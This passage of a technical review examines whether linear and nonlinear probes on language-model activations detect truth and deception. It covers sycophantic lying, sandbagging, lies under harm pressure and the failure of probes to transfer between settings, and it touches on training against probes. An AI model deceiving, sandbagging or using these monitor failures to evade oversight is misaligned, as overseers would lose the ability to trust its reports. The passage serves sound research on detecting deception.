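| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information |

They added two less familiar kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science question on its own. It then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the response counted as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

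For expectation-inverted lying, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then counted as a lie, because the user expected a false one.

Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to each other. A probe trained on definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Probes trained on those two kinds of lying also did poorly on the five kinds of truth, where the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28, well below chance.

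On the expectation-inverted dataset, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they tracked neither reliably. The interpretation depends partly on how lying is defined, since people might disagree about whether a true statement made while playing a liar is a lie. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying because abandoning an answer to please someone is a fairly ordinary kind of insincerity.

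#### One probe for all the datasets

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, including three older tests of deception. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, but that training on one kind of case fails to find it.

As in the example of lies and omissions, though, a joint probe could succeed even if the cases had little in common. This one has 8,192 weights and only ten datasets to cover, so many different settings of the weights could fit them all. The researchers tested it on new examples from the same datasets, whereas Azizian and colleagues tested theirs on a dataset left out of training.

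One useful control would be to swap the "true" and "false" labels in half of the datasets and retrain the joint probe. If it did equally well, its original success would be weak evidence of a shared representation. But there is some other evidence for a shared representation. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. Fitting each training dataset separately would not explain this transfer.

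#### Base models and chat models

Sycophantic lying was closer to other untruths in base models, before the post-training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The direction for sycophancy was also less similar to the directions for the other kinds of truth after post-training.

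Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing it would make a model less sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only with stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small. So how a probe is fitted can affect how separate two concepts look, even with the same cases and the same kind of probe.

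### Measuring similarity where the data vary

The ordinary cosine counts every dimension of the activation equally, but activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. A probe can have a large weight on a dimension that hardly varies, and this will have almost no effect on how it ranks examples. The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account. For probe directions *a* and *b*, it is

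cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. This is equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. If all dimensions vary equally and independently, it reduces to the ordinary cosine.

Take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their dot product is 1 − 9 = −8 and each has a squared length of 10, so their ordinary cosine is −0.8. Now suppose the data have variance 100 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second, with no correlation between the axes. The Mahalanobis cosine is

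(100 − 9 × 0.01) / (100 + 9 × 0.01) = 99.91 / 100.09 = 0.998

The second axis barely varies, so the probes' disagreement about it hardly matters. An activation of (10, 0.1), which is one standard deviation out on each axis, scores 10.3 on one probe and 9.7 on the other. The same two probes can look opposed, unrelated or nearly identical on different data:

| Variance on first axis | Variance on second axis | Mahalanobis cosine |
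|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100. They used both the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine to predict how well each probe would transfer to each dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including some whose probes transferred almost perfectly.

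This weakens the argument that low cosines show separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues had found that the ordinary cosine correlated with transfer at only 0.59 (R² = 0.35), which Ying and colleagues attribute to the cosine measure. The earlier finding that some probes fail to transfer still stands, because it doesn't depend on how similarity is measured.

#### Why the prediction is so accurate

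Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain the close fit mathematically. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores on true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each group. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow normal distributions, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is approximately

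s/√(4 + s²)

Both curves flatten as *s* grows, and at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The relationship held across three models and 24 datasets, on topics including truth and gender classification. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, whereas R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference-in-means probes, with an R² of 0.79, because these probes are often far from the best possible direction.

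Mathematically, the Mahalanobis cosine is nearly a measure of how well a probe transfers to the target dataset, so a high value adds little evidence of unity beyond the transfer result itself. Calculating it also requires labelled examples from that dataset. Its value can change when the source and target datasets are swapped, because the calculation then uses a different dataset's covariance.

The ordinary cosine still matters for steering, which adds the direction to the activation. In the example above, adding (1, 3) would raise the second coordinate by 30 standard deviations, and adding (1, −3) would lower it by the same amount. Two directions that are interchangeable as detectors could therefore have very different effects on the model.

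### When probes fail to transfer

A probe can fail to transfer even when two kinds of deception share a signal. Suppose deception in the training data shifts the activation by (1, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis. The first coordinate is a general sign of deception, and the second reflects something specific to the training data, such as a tone of voice. In the target data, deception shifts only the first coordinate, by 1.

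The best probe on the training data has direction (1, 4). Its AUROC is almost exactly 1 on the training data but only 0.63 on the target data, because most of its weight is on the second coordinate, which contributes only noise in the target data. A probe that used only the first coordinate would reach 0.92 on the target data. The general signal is present in both datasets, but training on the first dataset gave it too little weight.

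Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something like this in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and on deceptive reports about insider trading. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components, the main directions of variation in the training data. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data.

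| Probe | AUROC on insider trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, 19 components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing, components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With about 15 components chosen using sandbagging labels, the probe transferred nearly as well as one trained on the sandbagging data. But choosing components this way is itself a kind of training. Even if role-playing and sandbagging were unrelated, about half of the 100 available components would by chance have weights of the right sign for sandbagging, and the search could keep those. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

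Choosing components by their descriptions avoids this problem. A language model described what each component seemed to represent in the role-playing data and rated how likely it was to generalise, without seeing any target data. The components chosen this way closed 78 per cent of the gap on insider trading reports but 25 per cent on sandbagging. The evidence for a shared signal is therefore good for insider trading and weaker for sandbagging.

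Transfer can also improve when only the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts when the model just read the statements. When they prompted the model to evaluate each statement, the average AUROC rose to 0.96. The directions they found with differently worded instructions were also highly aligned.

#### Shared components with different directions

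Two behaviours can also depend on the same parts of a model but have different directions. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, in twelve open models. Pandey ranked the heads for sycophancy by how much their output changed when a user's claim was wrong instead of right. The top heads for sycophancy and the top heads for false statements with no user involved had a median overlap of 67 per cent.

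Agreement on matters of opinion also involved many of these heads, but there they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14). Comparing only the directions would not have revealed the shared heads.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent but only moved accuracy at judging facts from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads evidently help the model resist a user's mistaken belief, but it can judge isolated facts without them.

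Pandey also reports an AUROC of 0.83 for transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehood in Gemma, using probes restricted to the shared heads. Ying and colleagues found poor transfer, but the two studies trained their sycophancy probes on different kinds of cases. Pandey's sycophancy probe separates prompts in which the user is wrong from prompts in which the user is right, which is close to detecting a false statement. Ying and colleagues' probe detects whether the model has abandoned its own earlier answer.

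### When probes do transfer

A probe that transfers between datasets may be detecting shared wording rather than a shared concept. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth probes transfer across datasets, including to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording could explain such transfer, using a classifier given only short sequences from the text, with no access to the model.

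In one transfer test, the training data were statements about cities and their negations, and the test data were negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. Probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B and 70B reached 0.96 and 0.99, so surface wording can't explain their success.

The probes compared less favourably with the wording classifier when the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than". The classifier got every answer wrong, which makes sense because the numbers that tend to make one kind of statement true tend to make the other false. The 13B model's probe was almost as bad, with an accuracy of 0.07, while the 70B model's probe scored 0.55. The 13B probe may have relied on something close to wording here, even though it did well on translations.

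Even when transfer reflects real information about truth, the datasets may also have their own truth directions. Ying and colleagues tested this with a method that erases all the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. They erased truth for one of their five kinds of statement and retrained the probes. The probe for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy, but probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data.

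If all five kinds depended on a single shared direction, erasing it should have damaged them all. The retrained probes also transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on others. The researchers fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and most of the capacity was in subspaces shared by three to six datasets. Few subspaces were common to all the datasets or specific to one.

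### Removing one direction at a time

To find directions at both ends of this range, Ying and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and record its direction *v₁*.
2. Remove *v₁* from every activation, using the same formula as for removal above.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, record its direction *v₂*, and repeat.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they repeated the procedure within each dataset to find directions specific to it. Most of these worked well on their own dataset but performed close to chance on the others.

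The procedure found five general directions. The accuracy of *v₁* ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later general directions also did well across datasets. Talking about "the" truth direction is therefore misleading, because two orthogonal directions can both separate true from false across all the datasets, and many mixtures of the two would also work. Removing one of them would leave plenty of information about truth in the activations.

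Probes can find five orthogonal truth directions even if the model doesn't have five concepts of truth. Suppose truth always shifts the activation by (1, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. A difference in means would find that one direction. The best linear probe points along (1, 25), because the second axis is much less noisy. After we remove that direction, a probe along (25, −1) still has an AUROC of 0.91, so repeated projection finds two orthogonal truth directions even though there is only one shift.

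Intervention experiments also point to several directions. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of orthogonal directions that control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. They then removed random mixtures of the directions in each set while the model processed true statements. With sets of five directions, this made every answer wrong in Qwen 2.5 7B and 97 per cent of them in Gemma 2 9B, but only 27 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The larger models therefore seem to have at least five orthogonal directions that influence these answers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. However, some of the directions may control the choice between "Yes" and "No" more than any judgement about truth.

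#### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also added their directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to see which ones affected its answers. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but raised the probability of the wrong one more. These effects are small. The model favoured the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent more with the dataset-specific directions, and by about 7 per cent less with the general direction.

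Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring, while steering requires specific ones. One possible reason is that a general direction is a sum of specific directions, and only the specific ones influence the output. But the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from factual statements. The sycophancy-specific direction made the answers even worse than the general direction did. A fairer comparison would also include prompts that invite sycophancy, which might change the ranking.

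### How many dimensions does truth need?

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tries to measure how much information about truth lies along a single axis. The method uses pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and found the axis along which these differences were largest. The study then compared that axis with an ordinary linear probe in Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

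| Statements | AUROC of the single axis | AUROC of the full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| More obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Mixture with questions about misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth needs more dimensions when the model lacks the facts, especially when the statements are varied. But the full probe also computes a single weighted sum, so one direction is enough to reach 0.841 on the mixed statements. The gap shows how much worse the axis of largest difference is than the direction a trained probe finds, not how many dimensions truth needs.

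The size of the gap also depends on punctuation. Every statement in these tests ended with a full stop, and the activation came from that token. Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer, such as "star" or "planet", and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which would make truth look almost one-dimensional. Vicidomini argues that the axis then reflected the identity of the answer word, since it could predict truth slightly better than chance before the model had done any processing.

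The relationships between truth directions may be more stable than the directions themselves. Vicidomini found a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and calculated the cosines between these directions. The pattern of cosines was similar across 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. After correcting for measurement noise and leaving out kinds of fact that the models couldn't recall, the average correlation between two models' patterns was 0.80.

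Omitting the full stop rotated the overall truth axis until its cosine with the original was only 0.47, but the pattern of relationships between the separate axes stayed largely the same (correlation 0.78). Researchers could study deception in the same way, by measuring how the directions for lies, omissions and sycophancy relate to one another and checking whether the pattern recurs with different prompts and models.

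## Can a nonlinear probe unite what linear probes separate?

The probes in the last section all computed a single weighted sum of the activations. Two kinds of deception may share a pattern that no weighted sum can pick up but that a probe with a curved boundary could detect. However, a flexible enough boundary can also enclose cases that have nothing in common, so a nonlinear probe's success may reflect its flexibility more than any pattern the two kinds share in the model.

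### A case that needs a curved boundary

Expectation-inverted lying, described above, suggests a simple example. Let *x* be 1 if a statement is false and 0 if true. Let *y* be 1 if the listener expects false statements and 0 if they expect true ones. The speaker deceives by going against the expectation, so the deceptive cases (*x*, *y*) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

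If *x* and *y* are two coordinates of a model's activation, no linear probe can separate these cases. The probe's score, *w₁x* + *w₂y* + *b*, would have to be positive at both deceptive points and negative at both honest points. But the two deceptive scores and the two honest scores have the same sum, *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b*, which can't be both positive and negative. If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

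Adding a product of the two coordinates solves the problem:

s = x + y − 2xy

| Statement | Listener expects | (x, y) | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Truth | (1, 0) | 1 | Deceptive |
| True | Falsehood | (0, 1) | 1 | Deceptive |
| True | Truth | (0, 0) | 0 | Honest |
| False | Falsehood | (1, 1) | 0 | Honest |

Separate linear probes would make deception look like two opposite things. The best direction is (1, 0) for listeners who expect truth and (−1, 0) for listeners who expect falsehood. The cosine between these directions is −1, so each probe ranks the other's cases in reverse.

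The quadratic probe detects both kinds of deception, but only if its training data include both. Suppose every training example has *y* = 0. The score *x* + *y* − 2*xy* then fits perfectly, but so does *x* + *y* + 7*xy*, which gives the honest case (1, 1) a score of 9 and the deceptive case (0, 1) a score of 1. Because *y* and *xy* are zero in every example, the training data can't determine their coefficients. A nonlinear probe trained on one kind of deception can therefore fail to detect the other.

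It also matters whether the model itself combines *x* and *y*. An MLP in the model could combine them and write the result along a separate direction, and a linear probe would then succeed at the next layer. If linear probes fail at every layer and only nonlinear probes succeed, the model may represent *x* and *y* without ever combining them.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, test a safety concept with this structure: policy mismatch, which occurs when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier using one score for the risk in the prompt and another for refusal in the response detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906. A classifier that also used the product of the two scores reached 0.976. The linear classifier did much better than chance (0.5), perhaps because one kind of mismatch was much more common than the other.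 If 90 per cent of mismatches were harmful compliance, subtracting the refusal score from the risk score would give an AUROC of about 0.9, even if both scores were noise-free.

### Control tasks

If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any set of labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this ability.

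Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only do well by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

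| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its slight advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the network made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help.

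A comparable control for deception would give each scenario a random label and keep that label when the scenario is reworded. If a nonlinear probe learned the random labels as well as the real ones, its ability to unite lies and omissions would be weak evidence that the model represents them as one concept. The label-swapping check suggested above for the joint truth probe works on the same principle.

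### Description length

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe and how it is trained, so researchers have to search for good settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this search by counting the cost of the probe as well as its errors. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If she uses a probe to compress them, Bob needs the probe too:

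total length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

If the probe assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits at 0.99. With a complicated probe, the labels may take few bits to send, but the probe itself may take many.

In the second method, Alice sends a small block of labels, and she and Bob both train the same probe on it. She then uses that probe to compress the next block, and they retrain after each one, so she never has to send the probe itself. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples saves bits early, which makes the total message shorter.

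Voita and Titov applied both methods to the part-of-speech tasks. For activations from ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the first method used 85 kilobits to describe the real tags and 470 to describe the random ones, although the probe's accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. The second method gave similar lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. For the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the real tags still had the shorter description.

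Researchers could also use description length to test whether a concept is unified. For deception, they could compare the number of bits needed to send the labels for lies and omissions using one joint probe with the total using two separate probes. A much shorter joint description would suggest that the two kinds of deception share a pattern, though the pattern could be incidental.

### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

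Both methods evaluate a probe after someone has chosen its form. Lee and Kondor try to derive the form from two requirements.

The first is stability under a change of coordinates. Two models can produce the same outputs even if their activations are arranged differently. Lee and Kondor prove that, under some technical conditions, the final-layer activations of two such models differ only by an affine transformation, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to produce the same scores after any affine transformation. Otherwise, the probes could detect a concept in one model but not the other, even though both contain the same information.

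The second requirement is that the probes be simple. Lee and Kondor take this to mean that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and *x* + *y* − 2*xy* has degree 2.

Probes that use only a few coordinates, or a few products of coordinates, fail the first requirement. In one test, changing the coordinates altered a full quadratic probe's scores by no more than about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the same 50 terms before and after the change did much worse than predicting the average. This is another reason to be cautious about the sparse truth probes described above, whose overlap depends on the coordinates.

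The case against using small neural networks as probes is weaker. A network with 10 hidden units still has 10 hidden units after an affine transformation, so it meets the stability requirement. It fails the second requirement because the sum of two such networks generally needs 20 hidden units. Someone with a different definition of simplicity could reasonably keep using these probes.

The theorem also leaves the degree unspecified. Lee and Kondor placed points around a circle and alternated their labels across 2*N* regions. For every *N* from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree *N* − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree *N* were almost perfect. Increasing the degree can therefore unite increasingly scattered sets of cases, whether or not they belong together.

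Even a quadratic probe can be too flexible. For activations with 8,192 dimensions, a full quadratic probe has about 33.6 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor trained classifiers to detect whether a subject and verb agreed in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes on each word as inputs. In Pythia-410M, the AUROC was 0.755 for a linear classifier, 0.872 for a full quadratic one, and 0.955 for one limited to linear terms plus a single product of two weighted sums. The full quadratic classifier fit its training data almost perfectly, so overfitting probably explains why it did worse than the restricted one.

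Lee and Kondor's result about affine transformations covers only the final layer. They acknowledge that other changes of coordinates may matter in the middle layers, where researchers often look for deception.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Interventions might seem to avoid the problem, since they test what a model uses and not just what a probe can read. But nonlinear interventions have a similar weakness. Researchers often use them to ask whether a network implements a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction:

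1. Choose an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts an activation into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm.
2. Run the network on two inputs and copy those numbers from the second run into the first.
3. Convert the result back into an activation, let the network finish, and check whether its output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

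The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most earlier studies used linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
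- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can match each swap to an activation that produces the output the algorithm would give after that swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

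The last condition means that the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to them. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Using nonlinear maps, they matched it perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models, and they could also match it to trained models too small to do the task.

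In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps reached that accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear maps look more faithful, but they can't formally justify that intuition.

However, the nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Testing on new cases can therefore show that a map has merely memorised its training data. Someone who used a nonlinear map to find a single "deception variable" should check that the map also works on kinds of deception left out of training.

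Restricting the maps to linear functions could hide a variable that the model represents nonlinearly, but removing the restriction lets almost any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to resolve this dilemma, which their paper's title refers to, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to think a concept is linear can use linear maps, while others may have to examine how accuracy trades off against the map's complexity. This adds to the problem of multiple explanations described above, because even a single explanation can pass or fail depending on the map.

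### How much do nonlinear probes help?

For harmful prompts, the gains from nonlinear probes seem to be real but small. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed truncated polynomial classifiers, which add powers of projections to a linear probe:

s = b + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·h)³ + …

One squared projection would be enough for the worked example, because *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals (*x* − *y*)² at all four points. Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear part first, freeze it, then fit each higher power in turn. A user can stop after any term, so the same classifier contains an ordinary linear probe and several more flexible ones.

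They trained these classifiers up to degree 5 to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts designed to evade safety measures. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the test set:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 | Polynomial's gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
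| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Gains on some kinds of harm were larger than the average, with accuracy improving over linear probes by up to 10 per cent for particular categories of prompt in certain models. But the choice of test data affected scores far more than the shape of the probe did. The linear and polynomial probes had F1 scores between 95 and 99 on prompts held back from the training set, and scored 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set.

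#### One hyperplane or several

A linear probe's boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane. A detector can also use several hyperplanes and flag any activation that falls on the wrong side of at least one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a single linear probe with a detector that processes the activations nonlinearly and then applies 16 hyperplanes. The two separated harmful from benign text about equally well in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B before the models were fine-tuned against the detectors.

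A linear probe for dishonesty in Qwen3 14B had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples from the same dataset, so additional hyperplanes could barely improve it there. That dataset contained only lies the model had been instructed to tell, so the result doesn't show that one hyperplane would cover other kinds of deception.

Even if extra hyperplanes did help, they wouldn't show that the concept had several parts. In the worked example, one quadratic probe could flag an activation when (*x* − *y*)² is above 0.25, and a pair of linear probes could flag it when either *x* − *y* or *y* − *x* is above 0.5. Both methods flag the same activations, so the same boundary can take one probe or two, depending on the type of probe.

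#### Hallucinations

Nonlinear probes performed almost the same as linear ones in a study of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models paired examples of factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, had an average AUROC of 0.952. Replacing it with a neural network with 256 hidden units changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

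Lee and colleagues attribute most of the signal to a difference between the average factual and hallucinated activations. In the worked example, by contrast, the deceptive and honest points have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). When the researchers removed the difference in averages from the hallucination data, detection fell to chance. But a linear probe can detect little once the averages coincide, even if a nonlinear pattern remains, so the direct comparison with a neural network is better evidence that the boundary is close to linear.

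Each dataset had a linear boundary, but the datasets didn't share a single direction. Their difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12. In a small follow-up test on Qwen 2.5 7B, a direction found from the paired examples had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang where neural networks did beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in free-form text, so the advantage of nonlinear probes may depend on the setting.

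### Deception across different settings

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, provide the most direct test of whether more flexible probes help with varied kinds of deception. They trained probes using 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four kinds of lie from another benchmark, Liars' Bench:

- In the *convincing game*, a model tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
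- In *gender secret*, a model that knows the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In *harm-pressure choice*, a model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context.
- In *harm-pressure report*, a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. The early layer is 20 per cent of the way through the model and the later one is 66 per cent. The quadratic probe is a truncated polynomial classifier of degree 2.

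| Test | Logistic, early | Logistic, later | Quadratic, early | Quadratic, later | Upper bound, early | Upper bound, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

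The quadratic probe's AUROC averaged 0.42 over both layers and all four tests, compared with 0.47 for the logistic probe and 0.93 for the upper bound. The other probe designs also averaged below 0.5, with 0.48 for a probe restricted to a two-dimensional truth subspace and 0.41 for difference in means. Neither layer was consistently better. The logistic probe did better at the later layer on the convincing game and gender secret, but its AUROC on harm-pressure choice fell by more than half.

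The quadratic probe did outperform the logistic probe in Gemma 2 27B, with an average AUROC of 0.54 against 0.49. Much of the difference came from harm-pressure report, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and the logistic probe 0.35 on ordinary activations. But an average of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, and the upper bound averaged 0.77.

Moustafa and colleagues also compared Gemma's ordinary activations with features from a 131,072-feature SAE. The logistic probe's AUROC was the same for both on two of the tests and 0.04 to 0.05 lower with SAE features on the others. The SAE seems to have preserved most of the information the probe could use, but it didn't isolate a general deception signal.

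#### Why the training data matter more than the probe's shape

The upper bound also comes from a logistic probe, but one that uses different activations. After each response, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then recorded the activation at the last token. They trained the probe on half of each test dataset and evaluated it on the other half. Comparing 0.47 with 0.93 therefore mixes the effects of new training data and new activations.

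A better comparison is the study's follow-up probe, which used the same question, activations and kind of classifier but was trained on separate data. It averaged only 0.41 in Mistral, so the change in training data alone accounts for the rise to 0.93. A weighted sum can separate the honest and deceptive cases within each test dataset, so the main difficulty is finding the right weights without examples from that dataset.

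For example, on harm-pressure report, reversing the logistic probe's scores at the later layer would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87. The probe evidently responds to something that differs between the honest and deceptive cases, but in the wrong direction. This resembles the worked example when every training case has *y* = 0. A quadratic probe could express the reversal, but it could not learn it from its training data. Theoretical work from 2026 also places limits on what a probe of any shape can generalise to.

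The upper bound uses a separate probe for each dataset, and those probes may rely on incidental cues, so it isn't evidence that deception is a single thing. Training one linear probe on several domains together worked well in the experiments described above, but Moustafa and colleagues did not report a probe trained on all four of their test datasets.

Training on more varied lies wasn't enough by itself. Moustafa and colleagues compared logistic probes trained with only fabrications, only omissions, only exaggerations, a mixture of all three, or no DolusChat examples. The mixture was not the best choice for any test, and it had the lowest average at the early layer. Omissions worked best for harm-pressure report at both layers, while leaving out DolusChat worked best for gender secret. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact rankings may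 not be reliable.

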